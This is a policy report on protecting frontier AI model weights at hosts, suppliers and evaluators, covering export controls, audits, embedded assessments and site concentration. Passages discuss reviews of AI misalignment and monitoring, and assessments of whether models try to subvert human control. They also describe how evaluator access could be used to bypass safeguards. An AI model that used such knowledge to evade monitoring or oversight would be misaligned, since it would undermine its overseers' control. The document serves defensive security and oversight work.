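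The rule of November 2026 continues this emphasis. It again requires a licence to send advanced chips to several groups of countries, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will supply significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a large AI site holds. The bureau counts linked data centres together, and existing sites above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

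A developer has a reason to ask a foreign host who its other tenants are. A host that rents a large cluster to a Chinese company could lose its supply of new chips, and the developer would then have to move its models elsewhere.

The rule also treats hosts differently by nationality. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence. Companies are exempt if they or their parent company have their headquarters in the United States, as long as the shipments are reported. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while Nscale, a British company that also supplies Anthropic, would need one to equip an identical data centre there.

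Some of OpenAI's weights are likely already in the Emirates, though not necessarily those of its best model. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the Emirates to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. "Access" could include passing requests on to a data centre elsewhere. But Microsoft had also announced that its Copilot assistant, which runs largely on OpenAI's models, would process some Emirati customers' requests inside the country from early 2026, and a model's weights have to be in the memory of the machines that run it. The evidence about Anthropic's weights is weaker.

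Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the company's partnership with G42 might eventually send model weights to the Emirates. He described a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own limits on who could enter. This could protect the weights as well as an American site would if the developer or its American partner chose the guards and G42's staff couldn't overrule them, but the host government could still overrule everyone involved.

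American rules require a company to get a licence to send the chips to Abu Dhabi, but since November 2026 no entry on the control list has specifically covered the weights that will run on them. The government can fill this gap with conditions in the chip licence or with another private letter. Either might work well, but a developer comparing two foreign sites couldn't read the terms for both.

### Keeping the keys, or the weights, at home

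One response is that a developer can store encrypted copies anywhere if it keeps the keys in the United States, because the files are useless without them. US export law partly supports this. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. However, knowingly giving the key to someone who would need a licence for the technology counts the same as giving them the technology.

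This works well for backups but less well for a running model, because a government that controls the site has the physical access, time and skilled staff to attack the machine. If relations with the host country broke down, the developer could refuse to release keys to new machines, but those already running would keep the weights until someone switched them off.

Keeping keys in the developer's home country is more effective against demands made to employees than against a British notice to the parent company. A manager in Bengaluru or Abu Dhabi who can't release a key has nothing to surrender, whatever the penalty for refusing, and a developer could apply the same rule at every foreign site. The parent company could fight a British notice in court, but might have to leave the British market if it lost.

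The other reply is that the weights don't have to leave the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically serve foreign customers from American servers, so the weights never cross a border. That is probably too simple, since many foreign cloud regions offer Claude and Microsoft has promised to process requests in the Emirates. But serving foreign customers from the United States is technically easy for most uses. A message takes about a fifth of a second to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back, and a long answer takes ten seconds or more to generate, so few people would notice the delay.

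Developers are also under pressure to send weights abroad. Banks and governments often want their data to stay in the country, American sites are short of power, and Gulf investors will pay for buildings. The US government also wants foreign customers to use American technology, an aim the Bureau of Industry and Security restated when it announced the November restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A developer that kept every copy in the United States would lose some of this business to competitors that sent copies abroad.

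Storing the weights only in the developer's home country would remove most of the risk that a foreign government seizes a local copy. Staff abroad could still work through a restricted interface, which isn't a release of the weights under the traditional reading of export law. But the June letter applied to access as well as possession. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the use of Fable 5, although most had never needed to read its weights, and keeping the weights on a secure server in California would not have prevented this.

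## How can anyone check that a partner meets the standard?

A developer can search its own network to see whether its Tokyo office holds a copy of the weights, but it doesn't control a partner's machines, staff or records. It can question the partner, bind it by contract, accept a certificate, send auditors, hire people to try to break in, or use reports the partner's chips generate about themselves. This section uses an imaginary host called Fenwick to show how much each method proves.

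Fenwick rents out computing power in two buildings and runs a developer's model in the newer one, where a maintenance firm looks after the machines at night. The firm's technicians share one administrator account, protected only by a password. Three people who have left the firm still know the password.

### From a questionnaire to a signed statement

A questionnaire shows only that somebody at the supplier gave certain answers. When the developer asks whether every employee with administrator access uses a hardware security key, Fenwick truthfully answers yes, because the technicians aren't its employees. Questionnaires still let the developer sort hundreds of suppliers with little effort by how close they come to the weights, and a false written answer gives the developer grounds to end the contract.

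A contract clause proves that the supplier has accepted a duty. Fenwick signs a flow-down clause that requires a separate login for everyone who can reach the weights. It passes the clause on to the maintenance firm, whose manager also signs, but nobody changes the shared account. If a thief uses that account to copy the weights, the developer can sue, but Fenwick may not have the money to pay, and the stolen copy will still exist. The most useful clause is probably the one that lets the developer inspect, since Fenwick could otherwise refuse every stronger check.

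A certificate means that an outsider has at least examined the partner's security. A SOC 2 report, common in the American software industry, gives an accounting firm's opinion on controls that the supplier has described. The stronger version, Type II, covers how well those controls worked over several months. ISO 27001, an international standard, certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks, but the company chooses which parts of its business to include. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is stricter because the government sets the controls, more than 300 of them at the middle level, and requires regular reports after approval.

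Fenwick has both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Its accountants tested 25 of its 400 administrator accounts, so they had a 94 percent chance of missing the shared one. They didn't examine the maintenance firm either, because a company can leave its suppliers' controls out of a SOC 2 report if it discloses the omission.

Stricter reviews can miss similar things. The Defense Department cloud that Microsoft's engineers in China helped maintain had passed the US government's checks. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft gave the department a security plan that mentioned escorted staff but not that any of them were in China.

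Fenwick fails when the developer sends its own auditors. They ask for a list of every account that can log into the machines holding the weights, and find one that they can't match to a named person. The accountants had to form an opinion on the whole company, while these auditors had a single question and could check every relevant account. But an audit only covers the day it takes place, so Fenwick could close the account in May and open another in June. Auditors also rely largely on records from the host, which is a weakness if the host is the suspected thief.

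The largest cloud companies generally offer customers certificates instead of letting each one inspect their buildings. European banks have more power because, since January 2025, an EU law on the financial sector's digital resilience has required their contracts for critical services to include inspection rights, and banks may share an audit. In November 2025, EU supervisors also placed the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft under direct oversight. These supervisors focus on keeping banks running, so a developer can't count on them to protect its weights.

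A simulated attack can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose Fenwick fixes the account and the developer hires five people to spend four weeks trying to break in. They find that the system controlling the building's cooling shares a network with the machines. That discovery proves that a way in exists. Finding nothing would have proved much less, because the team had 20 person-weeks, while the routine state operation RAND describes has 100 specialists for a year, or 260 times as much labour. The testers also can't bribe or threaten a technician.

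In continuous attestation, a chip proves what software it is running before it receives the key to the weights. This is the only one of the six checks that repeats automatically. It gives the strongest proof but covers the least, because it shows only which software is running. If a technician used the shared account to restart an approved machine, the chip would report exactly the software the developer expected. The report wouldn't show who was at the keyboard or whether the door was locked, so a developer that had attestation at Fenwick would still need the audit.

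### US defence contractors

The US Defense Department relied on contract clauses for years. By the end of 2017, contractors that handled its sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 NIST requirements and impose them on subcontractors that received the information. By signing, a contractor in effect declared that it complied.

In 2019, the department's inspector general reported that the contractors its auditors had visited did not consistently use multifactor login, enforce strong passwords or fix known weaknesses, although they had agreed to do all of this.

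From late 2020, the US Department of Defense required contractors to score their own cybersecurity on a scale from -203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was -142. It corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

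That error was extreme, but low scores were common. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87 percent had scores below 70, when full compliance required 110. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in showing that contractors fall short. In its later surveys, the share of contractors that felt fully ready for an outside assessment fell from 4 percent in 2024 to 1 percent in 2025. Contractors may have become less confident as the assessments approached and they learned what assessors would ask for.

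The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. It has three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, which a company checks itself every year.
- Level 2 has the same 110 requirements as before. For most companies at this level, an accredited outside assessor checks them every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive work, and the government's own assessors check those.

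At every level, a senior company official also has to affirm each year that the company still complies, which makes it easier to pursue the company for a false claim. A company that scores at least 80 percent at Level 2 can start work with some lesser requirements unmet, but must meet them within 180 days. A cloud host that holds the information must meet FedRAMP's Moderate level or an equivalent. The lead contractor must confirm that a subcontractor has the required level before giving it the work.

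The department published the first version in January 2020 but didn't begin writing the requirement into contracts until November 2025. It scheduled the wider use of outside assessments for a year later. When the contract requirement began, several hundred of the roughly 80,000 companies that the department expected to need a Level 2 certificate had one. The assessors also needed checking, because the inspector general found in January 2025 that the department had not made sure the assessment companies met all the conditions for approval.

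It's too early to know whether certified contractors lose fewer secrets. The defence record is good evidence that contractors' signed assurances and self-scores overstate compliance, but it is weaker evidence that CMMC will fix this.

### SWIFT and the Bangladesh Bank theft

SWIFT is a cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment instructions totaling nearly $1 billion. Banks stopped most of the payments, but $81 million reached the Philippines. The thieves had installed software at the central bank that hid the records of what they had done.

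The hackers who stole from Bangladesh Bank never broke into SWIFT's own network. They took over the bank's systems in Dhaka and sent messages that other banks trusted, which let them steal money the bank held in New York. Similarly, if one company hosting a developer's model weights is careless, attackers could steal the weights there without breaking into the developer's own network.

SWIFT responded with its Customer Security Programme. In April 2017, it published 16 mandatory controls and 11 optional ones, and gave members until the end of the year to state which they met. By that deadline, 89 percent had done so, and they accounted for more than 99 percent of the network's traffic. A year later, the share of members was 94 percent. These figures count all members that submitted a statement, including any that admitted to missing controls.

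SWIFT then put more pressure on members to submit statements and meet the controls. From 2018, it could report members that hadn't submitted a statement to their financial supervisors, and from 2019 it could also report those that missed a mandatory control. A bank could ask to see another member's statement before deciding how far to trust that member's payments. Since 2021, somebody independent of the people who run the controls has had to check each statement, although the checker may be the bank's own internal audit department. The number of mandatory controls has also grown to about 25.

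Its effect on theft is hard to measure. SWIFT reported in 2019 that thieves had typically attempted payments of tens of millions of dollars before 2018, and between $250,000 and $2 million since. Smaller attempts do less damage, but thieves may have chosen them because they attract less attention. Hackers linked to North Korea, whom the US government blames for the Bangladesh theft, have also turned largely to cryptocurrency exchanges, perhaps because banks became harder to rob, or perhaps only because the exchanges were easier targets.

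In February 2018, six weeks after the first deadline, India's Punjab National Bank disclosed losses of about $1.8 billion from fraud. It said employees had for years used its SWIFT connection to send guarantees that they never entered in its books. The employees had valid logins, so a programme built mainly to keep hackers out would have been unlikely to stop them.

### Why the same pressure is weaker on AI suppliers

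SWIFT got nearly nine in ten members to respond within nine months, while fewer than one in a hundred of the defence contractors that needed a Level 2 certificate had one after almost six years. Responding to SWIFT meant submitting a statement, which is cheap, but a certificate required an outside assessment, which the Defense Department estimated would cost a small company about $100,000. In both industries, companies acted once they stood to lose something they couldn't easily replace, whether defence contracts or the trust of supervisors and other banks.

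The Defense Department can refuse to buy from anyone who fails to meet its standard, and many contractors have no other customer of that size. A frontier developer can put similar pressure on a labelling firm, which may depend on a few large customers. It has much less power over a cloud host such as Amazon, which it can't easily drop and which has millions of other customers.

Government authorities also help enforce both schemes. A contractor that lies about its score can face a fraud case, and a bank that ignores SWIFT's controls may have to explain itself to its supervisor. A host that gives a developer a false answer risks a private lawsuit at most, and no authority collects or compares these answers.

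Each scheme also has a single set of rules. Frontier developers each write their own, so a supplier that fails one developer's review can still sell to another. Anthropic's shared practices for outside testers are a small exception, because testers must accept them to get the work, as suppliers must with CMMC on a much larger scale.

However, a developer has far fewer companies to check than SWIFT, which had thousands of members, or the Defense Department, which has tens of thousands of contractors. Perhaps a dozen companies can reach the developer's weights, and it could afford to send a good team to each one every year if they let the team in.

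### How much access an evaluator needs

Outside evaluators can check a developer more independently than its own staff can, but each evaluator with useful access is another outside party that must be kept secure. Until recently, few evaluators had much access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often gave evaluators little information and only days to do their work. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

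Charnock and colleagues separate access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers, with basic documents | A small update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal signals, fine-tune it, and read detailed documents | A large rise in ability |
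| AL3 | Examine the model's internal workings in full, with comprehensive documents | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Each step makes a test more rigorous. An evaluator limited to questions and answers may miss a dangerous ability that the model doesn't readily display. More time also allows evaluators to rerun a test that made a model look more dangerous than it is.

But an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can sometimes work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. One who can fine-tune the model may learn how to bypass its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This is now a practical concern because METR has staff inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI's models too.

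The simplest form of AL3 lets the evaluator read the weights, which conflicts with RAND's SL3 because SL3 bars third parties from accessing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the evaluator's tools on the model without releasing the weights. For documents, they suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and records of every file opened. They think these measures can probably contain the risks, mainly because other industries use them. Their guess is reasonable, but the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

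The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security side in more detail, with funding from Google. After three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, listed seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer trained it
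- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the work ends

They found that restricting evaluators to low-level access doesn't remove the danger, because a low-level login can be used to gain a more powerful one. Stolen credentials and access left in place after it is no longer needed make all the other risks worse. Both problems also appeared in the supplier breaches, and the same remedies apply.

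Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. Most of their examples don't involve evaluators. In one, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that contained a list of websites to use in fine-tuning. The closest case to a leak by an evaluator is that of Meta's LLaMA, which leaked through approved researchers. So the case for caution rests more on what evaluators could do than on recorded incidents. But when developers restrict access for fear of leaks, evaluators can't do thorough work.

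The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights. Hardware attestation helped enforce this arrangement, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself and gave Google the results in confidence, but it still had to trust Google for part of the process.

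None of this would have uncovered Fenwick's shared account, because an evaluator can study every layer of a model without learning who else has copied it. RUSI's version of AL3 includes documents on the developer's security architecture, but those are the developer's own description.

### What METR's October review could establish

METR's review of 20 October 2026 illustrates what an evaluator can learn from documents alone. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new form of access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted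 the review but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

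Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and they had more of that evidence than the public did. They couldn't establish that any control worked as Anthropic described, because they hadn't tested the controls or inspected any systems.

Weight security was a very small part of what METR read. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it in an appendix to the section under review, among the measures that could block a misbehaving model, and shows that it takes up less than a page. METR agreed that the risk was low, but that does not establish that a thief would fail to steal the weights, and a customer cannot use it to judge any particular host.

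### Evaluators inside the company

The access that began in October is much deeper. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to let evaluators "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Those commitments include protecting the weights, so the promise is broad enough to cover the companies that host them. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can study the evidence and report their conclusions.

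*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes but can require redactions. METR is allowed to disclose that it has made redactions and whether its findings depend on the missing material. Its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research therefore included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

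METR had a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a great deal of other unpublished data to test it against, and it disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The October review dealt with another subject, so comparing the two can't prove that better access produced the sharper finding.

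Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, too few staff, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one source of dependence but not the others. Gyges seems right about authority, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to fix a problem, while METR can only report it.

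OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The organisations' terms vary a good deal.

| Assessor | Arrangement | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
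| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and its monitoring | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Researchers who analyse models' internal workings | Problems that arise during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

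Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have comparable access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

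Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the scheme fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. The assessors do have some protection against being quietly overruled. Apollo Research stresses in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

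Some of the restrictions make sense for weight security. Transluce accepts that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and will supply the devices they use on site, so Transluce's staff follow much the same physical rules as OpenAI's employees. The limits on conversation are harder to defend, because a list of people to consult about alignment is unlikely to include the engineer who knows that a host's logs arrive three days late.

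### Do they check hosts and suppliers?

None of the published assessment scopes includes security at hosts or suppliers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes work on alignment, on whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI speeds up research. The four assessments at OpenAI cover how models behave and how the company monitors them. An assessor could notice a weakness at a host while reviewing monitoring records, but nobody is assigned to look for one.

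The argument for embedding evaluators also applies to hosts, because many of the places where a model runs belong to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and gives the example of whether monitoring covers every place the model runs.

Anthropic can let METR into its own offices, but not into a data centre that Amazon owns. Amazon would have to agree, probably in the hosting contract, that named outsiders may inspect the building, the list of administrators and the logs. It would be showing its security to people who also work inside competing AI developers, and other customers' secrets are in the same building.

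## Is one standard everywhere better than fewer places holding the weights?

A developer that can't inspect every host closely can still reduce the risk by bringing every place that holds the weights up to one security standard. Alternatively, it can keep the weights in a few well-secured places and give everyone else a controlled connection, through which they can use or study the model but not copy it. Most developers will do some of both, but money and engineering time spent on one approach aren't available for the other.

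### The weakest site

Suppose, for illustration, that ten sites hold the same model and each has a 1 percent chance per year of having it stolen. If a theft at one site does not change the chance of a theft at another, the chance that all ten avoid theft for the year is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 percent. The chance of at least one theft is 9.6 percent.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft per year |
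|---|---|
| Ten at 1 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Nine at 1 percent, one at 10 percent | 17.8 percent |
| Nine at 0.1 percent, one at 10 percent | 10.8 percent |
| Nine at 1 percent, after closing the weak one | 8.6 percent |
| Three at 1 percent | 3.0 percent |

One neglected site among the ten nearly doubles the developer's risk. Lowering that site's risk to the ordinary 1 percent would help more than making the other nine sites ten times safer.

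The table also shows that a uniform standard has limits, since ten equally secure sites have more than three times the combined risk of three such sites. To match the three, each of the ten would have to cut its annual risk to 0.3 percent. Over five years, the chance of a theft is about 40 percent with ten sites and 14 percent with three.

This comparison slightly understates the risk of using three sites, because the other seven still have connections that an attacker could abuse. If each connection adds a 0.1 percent chance of theft, the total rises from 3.0 to 3.6 percent. Attackers might also concentrate on the three remaining sites, but the risk at each would have to rise above 3.3 percent before ten sites would have been safer.

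### When every site runs the same software

Sites often run the same programs, so their risks are not independent. Suppose the whole 1 percent risk at each site comes from one program that all ten use. The sites are then either all exposed or all safe, so the chance of a theft is 1 percent rather than 9.6 percent. On these assumptions, identical software is safer, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and ten different programs would give the thief ten chances to find a flaw.

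In practice, the risk may not stay at 1 percent. According to RAND, states and other large groups invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because they can reuse each flaw against many targets with little extra effort. A developer that standardises on a popular product faces all the attackers who study it. OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt connections, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years.

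Shared software is most dangerous when several defences at one site depend on it. Suppose each site has two layers of defence, and attackers get through each layer in 10 percent of years. If the layers are independent, attackers get through both in 1 percent of years. If both layers rely on the same program, one flaw lets attackers through both, and the site's risk is 10 percent. If every site uses that program, the overall risk is 10 percent whether the developer has ten sites or three, so a developer that cut its sites to three would lose most of the benefit.

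The variety should therefore be between the layers at each site rather than between sites. Using different layers at a site makes it harder to break into, but giving each site a different single defense lets an attacker choose which one to face. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft follows this principle by calling for two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, on every link between facilities. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Variety also adds complexity, which the NIST guidance underlying the SL5 draft warns can lead to mistakes.

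Identical controls can add risk because one flaw could let an attacker through every layer at every site. Requiring equally strong controls avoids this problem because sites can still choose different products.

### The case for fewer places

Fewer sites also mean fewer people with physical access to the machines. If each site has 30 administrators and technicians, ten sites have 300 and three have 90. A developer could realistically interview, train and monitor 90 people. Developers can also limit access among their own employees. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumed that about 1,000 employees at leading American developers could interact with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. A controlled connection would let most of them keep working without access to the weights file.

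The strictest measures are also more practical at a few sites than at many. Armed guards, shielded rooms and tamper-proof equipment cost about the same for a small installation as for a somewhat larger one, so a developer with fewer sites can afford more of them at each. In Dean's forecast, which accompanies a fictional scenario about AI in 2027, China reaches the highest security level a few months before the United States, partly because its computing is in one large zone while American data centres are scattered. This is a forecaster's judgement, not evidence from a real project.

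Outsiders could check a few sites more easily than many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could check that others are keeping a promise about how they use AI. Inspectors would have to monitor every running copy of a model, so the paper proposes confining the weights to the data centre that trained them and perhaps a few others. A developer's auditor also has to check every site that holds the weights, though on a smaller scale.

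Keeping the weights in fewer places does much less to protect training methods, which staff carry in their heads wherever they work. These methods are valuable too. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

### The case against it

For ordinary chat, distance is a weak objection to keeping the weights in fewer places, since few people would notice a fifth of a second's delay on a question sent from Abu Dhabi to Virginia. But a program that calls the model 500 times in a row would spend an extra 100 seconds waiting. People would also notice the delay in a spoken conversation, where the usual pause between speakers is about a fifth of a second.

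Some customers and governments insist on local hosting, and a developer that refuses will lose their business. Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic could not move all the work it now spreads over several hosts into three buildings unless those buildings had enough power and chips. RAND also assumes that customers need nearly constant online access, which limits how far a developer can isolate its models.

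With fewer sites, a developer needs more spare capacity to keep serving everyone after losing one. A developer with three equal sites needs 50 percent more capacity than its customers use, while one with ten needs only 11 percent more. The spare chips can run research that the developer is willing to interrupt. At SL5, though, RAND puts security so far ahead of availability that engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

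Critics of concentration also say that it makes each site a more valuable target. This is a good argument about sabotage, since destroying one of three sites does more damage than destroying one of ten. But each site holds the complete model however many sites there are, so concentration gives a thief more to steal only if the developer puts several different models in the same building.

New hardware could eventually make it less important to limit how many buildings hold the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware modules to guard the weights where ordinary confidential computing isn't strong enough. RAND recommended developing similar devices in 2024. If they worked, each module would be a small, highly secure space inside an ordinary data centre. The modules are still a research goal, so a developer can't base next year's plans on them.

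### Can anyone reach the strictest level?

Supporters of an SL5 programme want to start early because parts of it take years. Chip makers must build some of the protections into their hardware designs, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't influence those designs afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that securing supply chains and facilities would probably take years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present path will probably reach SL5 only after AI can automate AI research, which is when the weights would be most worth stealing.

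Nevo argues that the market won't solve this, because a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. He wants the US government to help make SL5 an option, which developers wouldn't have to use until a model requires it. He thinks preparing the option doesn't by itself slow AI progress. Security professionals Dean polled at workshops largely agreed that companies would need government help.

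Sceptics reply that no company will accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. They expect managers to replace strict measures with weaker ones and treat the two as equivalent. Some also doubt that even the full set of measures could protect weights in daily use from a determined superpower for two years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls superpower-proof security implausible, partly because a developer would lose foreign researchers and have to relocate staff. It recommends many overlapping defences instead of an airtight guarantee.

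Some of RAND's experts thought its SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Part of the disagreement is about what success means. Dean counts a developer as secure at a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt lasting up to two months. A developer that only just met this definition would have a 74 percent chance of defeating all of six independent attempts by a state in one year, and a 54 percent chance of defeating all of twelve over two years. A supporter could truthfully say that this developer had reached SL5 even though, as a sceptic could point out, it would probably lose its weights eventually.

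Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated networks, so the prediction that nobody will adopt isolation looks too strong. The SL5 Task Force is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. Isolation may be less of a burden for an AI developer than for other companies, because the developer can run its own models inside the isolated network to help its engineers.

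The sceptics have a stronger case about models that serve customers, because those need an internet connection. Their case is also stronger about supply chains, because a developer depends on chip makers and thousands of pieces of outside software. Their warning about weak substitutes is useful too, since a developer could isolate one research model, announce that it had adopted isolation, and leave its commercial models as exposed as before.

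### What would it cost?

Public estimates are rough. Nevo expects SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars. If the total were $30 billion, it would be about 5 percent of the $567 billion that Anthropic may spend on computing under its current plans. That is a large sum, but a frontier developer or the US government could afford it.

Dean estimated that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about twelve months with top-priority government support. That is fast, given how long it takes to produce chips and construct buildings, and the estimate assumes a national emergency in which China has already stolen a leading American model.

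Slower research could matter more than the money. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, wants developers to isolate systems, tighten supply chains and restrict staff access, but Mehta reports that these measures could slow the development of models. Neither gives a figure for the slowdown. If isolation slowed research by 10 percent, a developer would fall about five weeks behind in a year, which is a long time in this industry. Anthropic may be able to measure the effect with its prototypes, though it would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

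Waiting could make the loss worse. The online essay *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues that if security suddenly becomes urgent, engineers will have to use whatever their company can put together quickly. A company that starts early can test a system and fix its worst annoyances before everyone depends on it.

Responding to an attack is expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an incident. Anthropic's computing cost about $61 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so shutting down a tenth of it for a day would waste about $6 million. A security team that has to justify that loss on suspicion alone may wait too long. It would be sensible to agree in advance who can order a shutdown and on what evidence.

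### A zoning plan for three offices, two hosts and forty suppliers

Marlow, an imaginary developer, has research offices in San Francisco and London and a sales office in Singapore. It uses two hosts. Ashby leases it a whole American building with the newest chips. Fenwick, the host whose technicians shared a password, has since fixed that problem, but it runs older chips in data centres shared by many customers.

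At first, both research offices and both hosts have copies of Marlow's newest model. Marlow decides to keep the newest weights only in Ashby's building. Fenwick gets the previous model, which would do less harm if stolen. Fenwick uses it to serve customers who need local hosting, and can take over with it if Ashby's building fails.

| Who | What they may reach | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Nine custodians at Ashby's building | The machines that hold the newest weights | They work in pairs, and hardware caps outgoing data |
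| Researchers in San Francisco and London | An interface for testing and fine-tuning the newest model | The interface has no command for copying the weights and accepts only reviewed code |
| Marlow's AI agents | Smaller models and experiments on separate machines | Those machines have no direct access to the newest weights |
| All other staff, including everyone in Singapore | The running model, as customers use it | They have no research accounts |
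| Ashby's technicians | The building and its hardware | A custodian escorts them, and the weights stay encrypted outside protected memory |
| Fenwick's technicians | Machines running the previous model | Fenwick never receives the newest weights or their key |
| Two suppliers of software for the machines with the newest weights | Nothing directly | Marlow tests and signs every update before installing it |
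| Three data-labelling firms and two outside testers | The models that each task requires | Their access ends with the task |
| Eight suppliers that hold staff or customer data | Only that data | Contracts require prompt notice of a breach |
| The other twenty-five suppliers | No models or sensitive data | They have no accounts on Marlow's systems |

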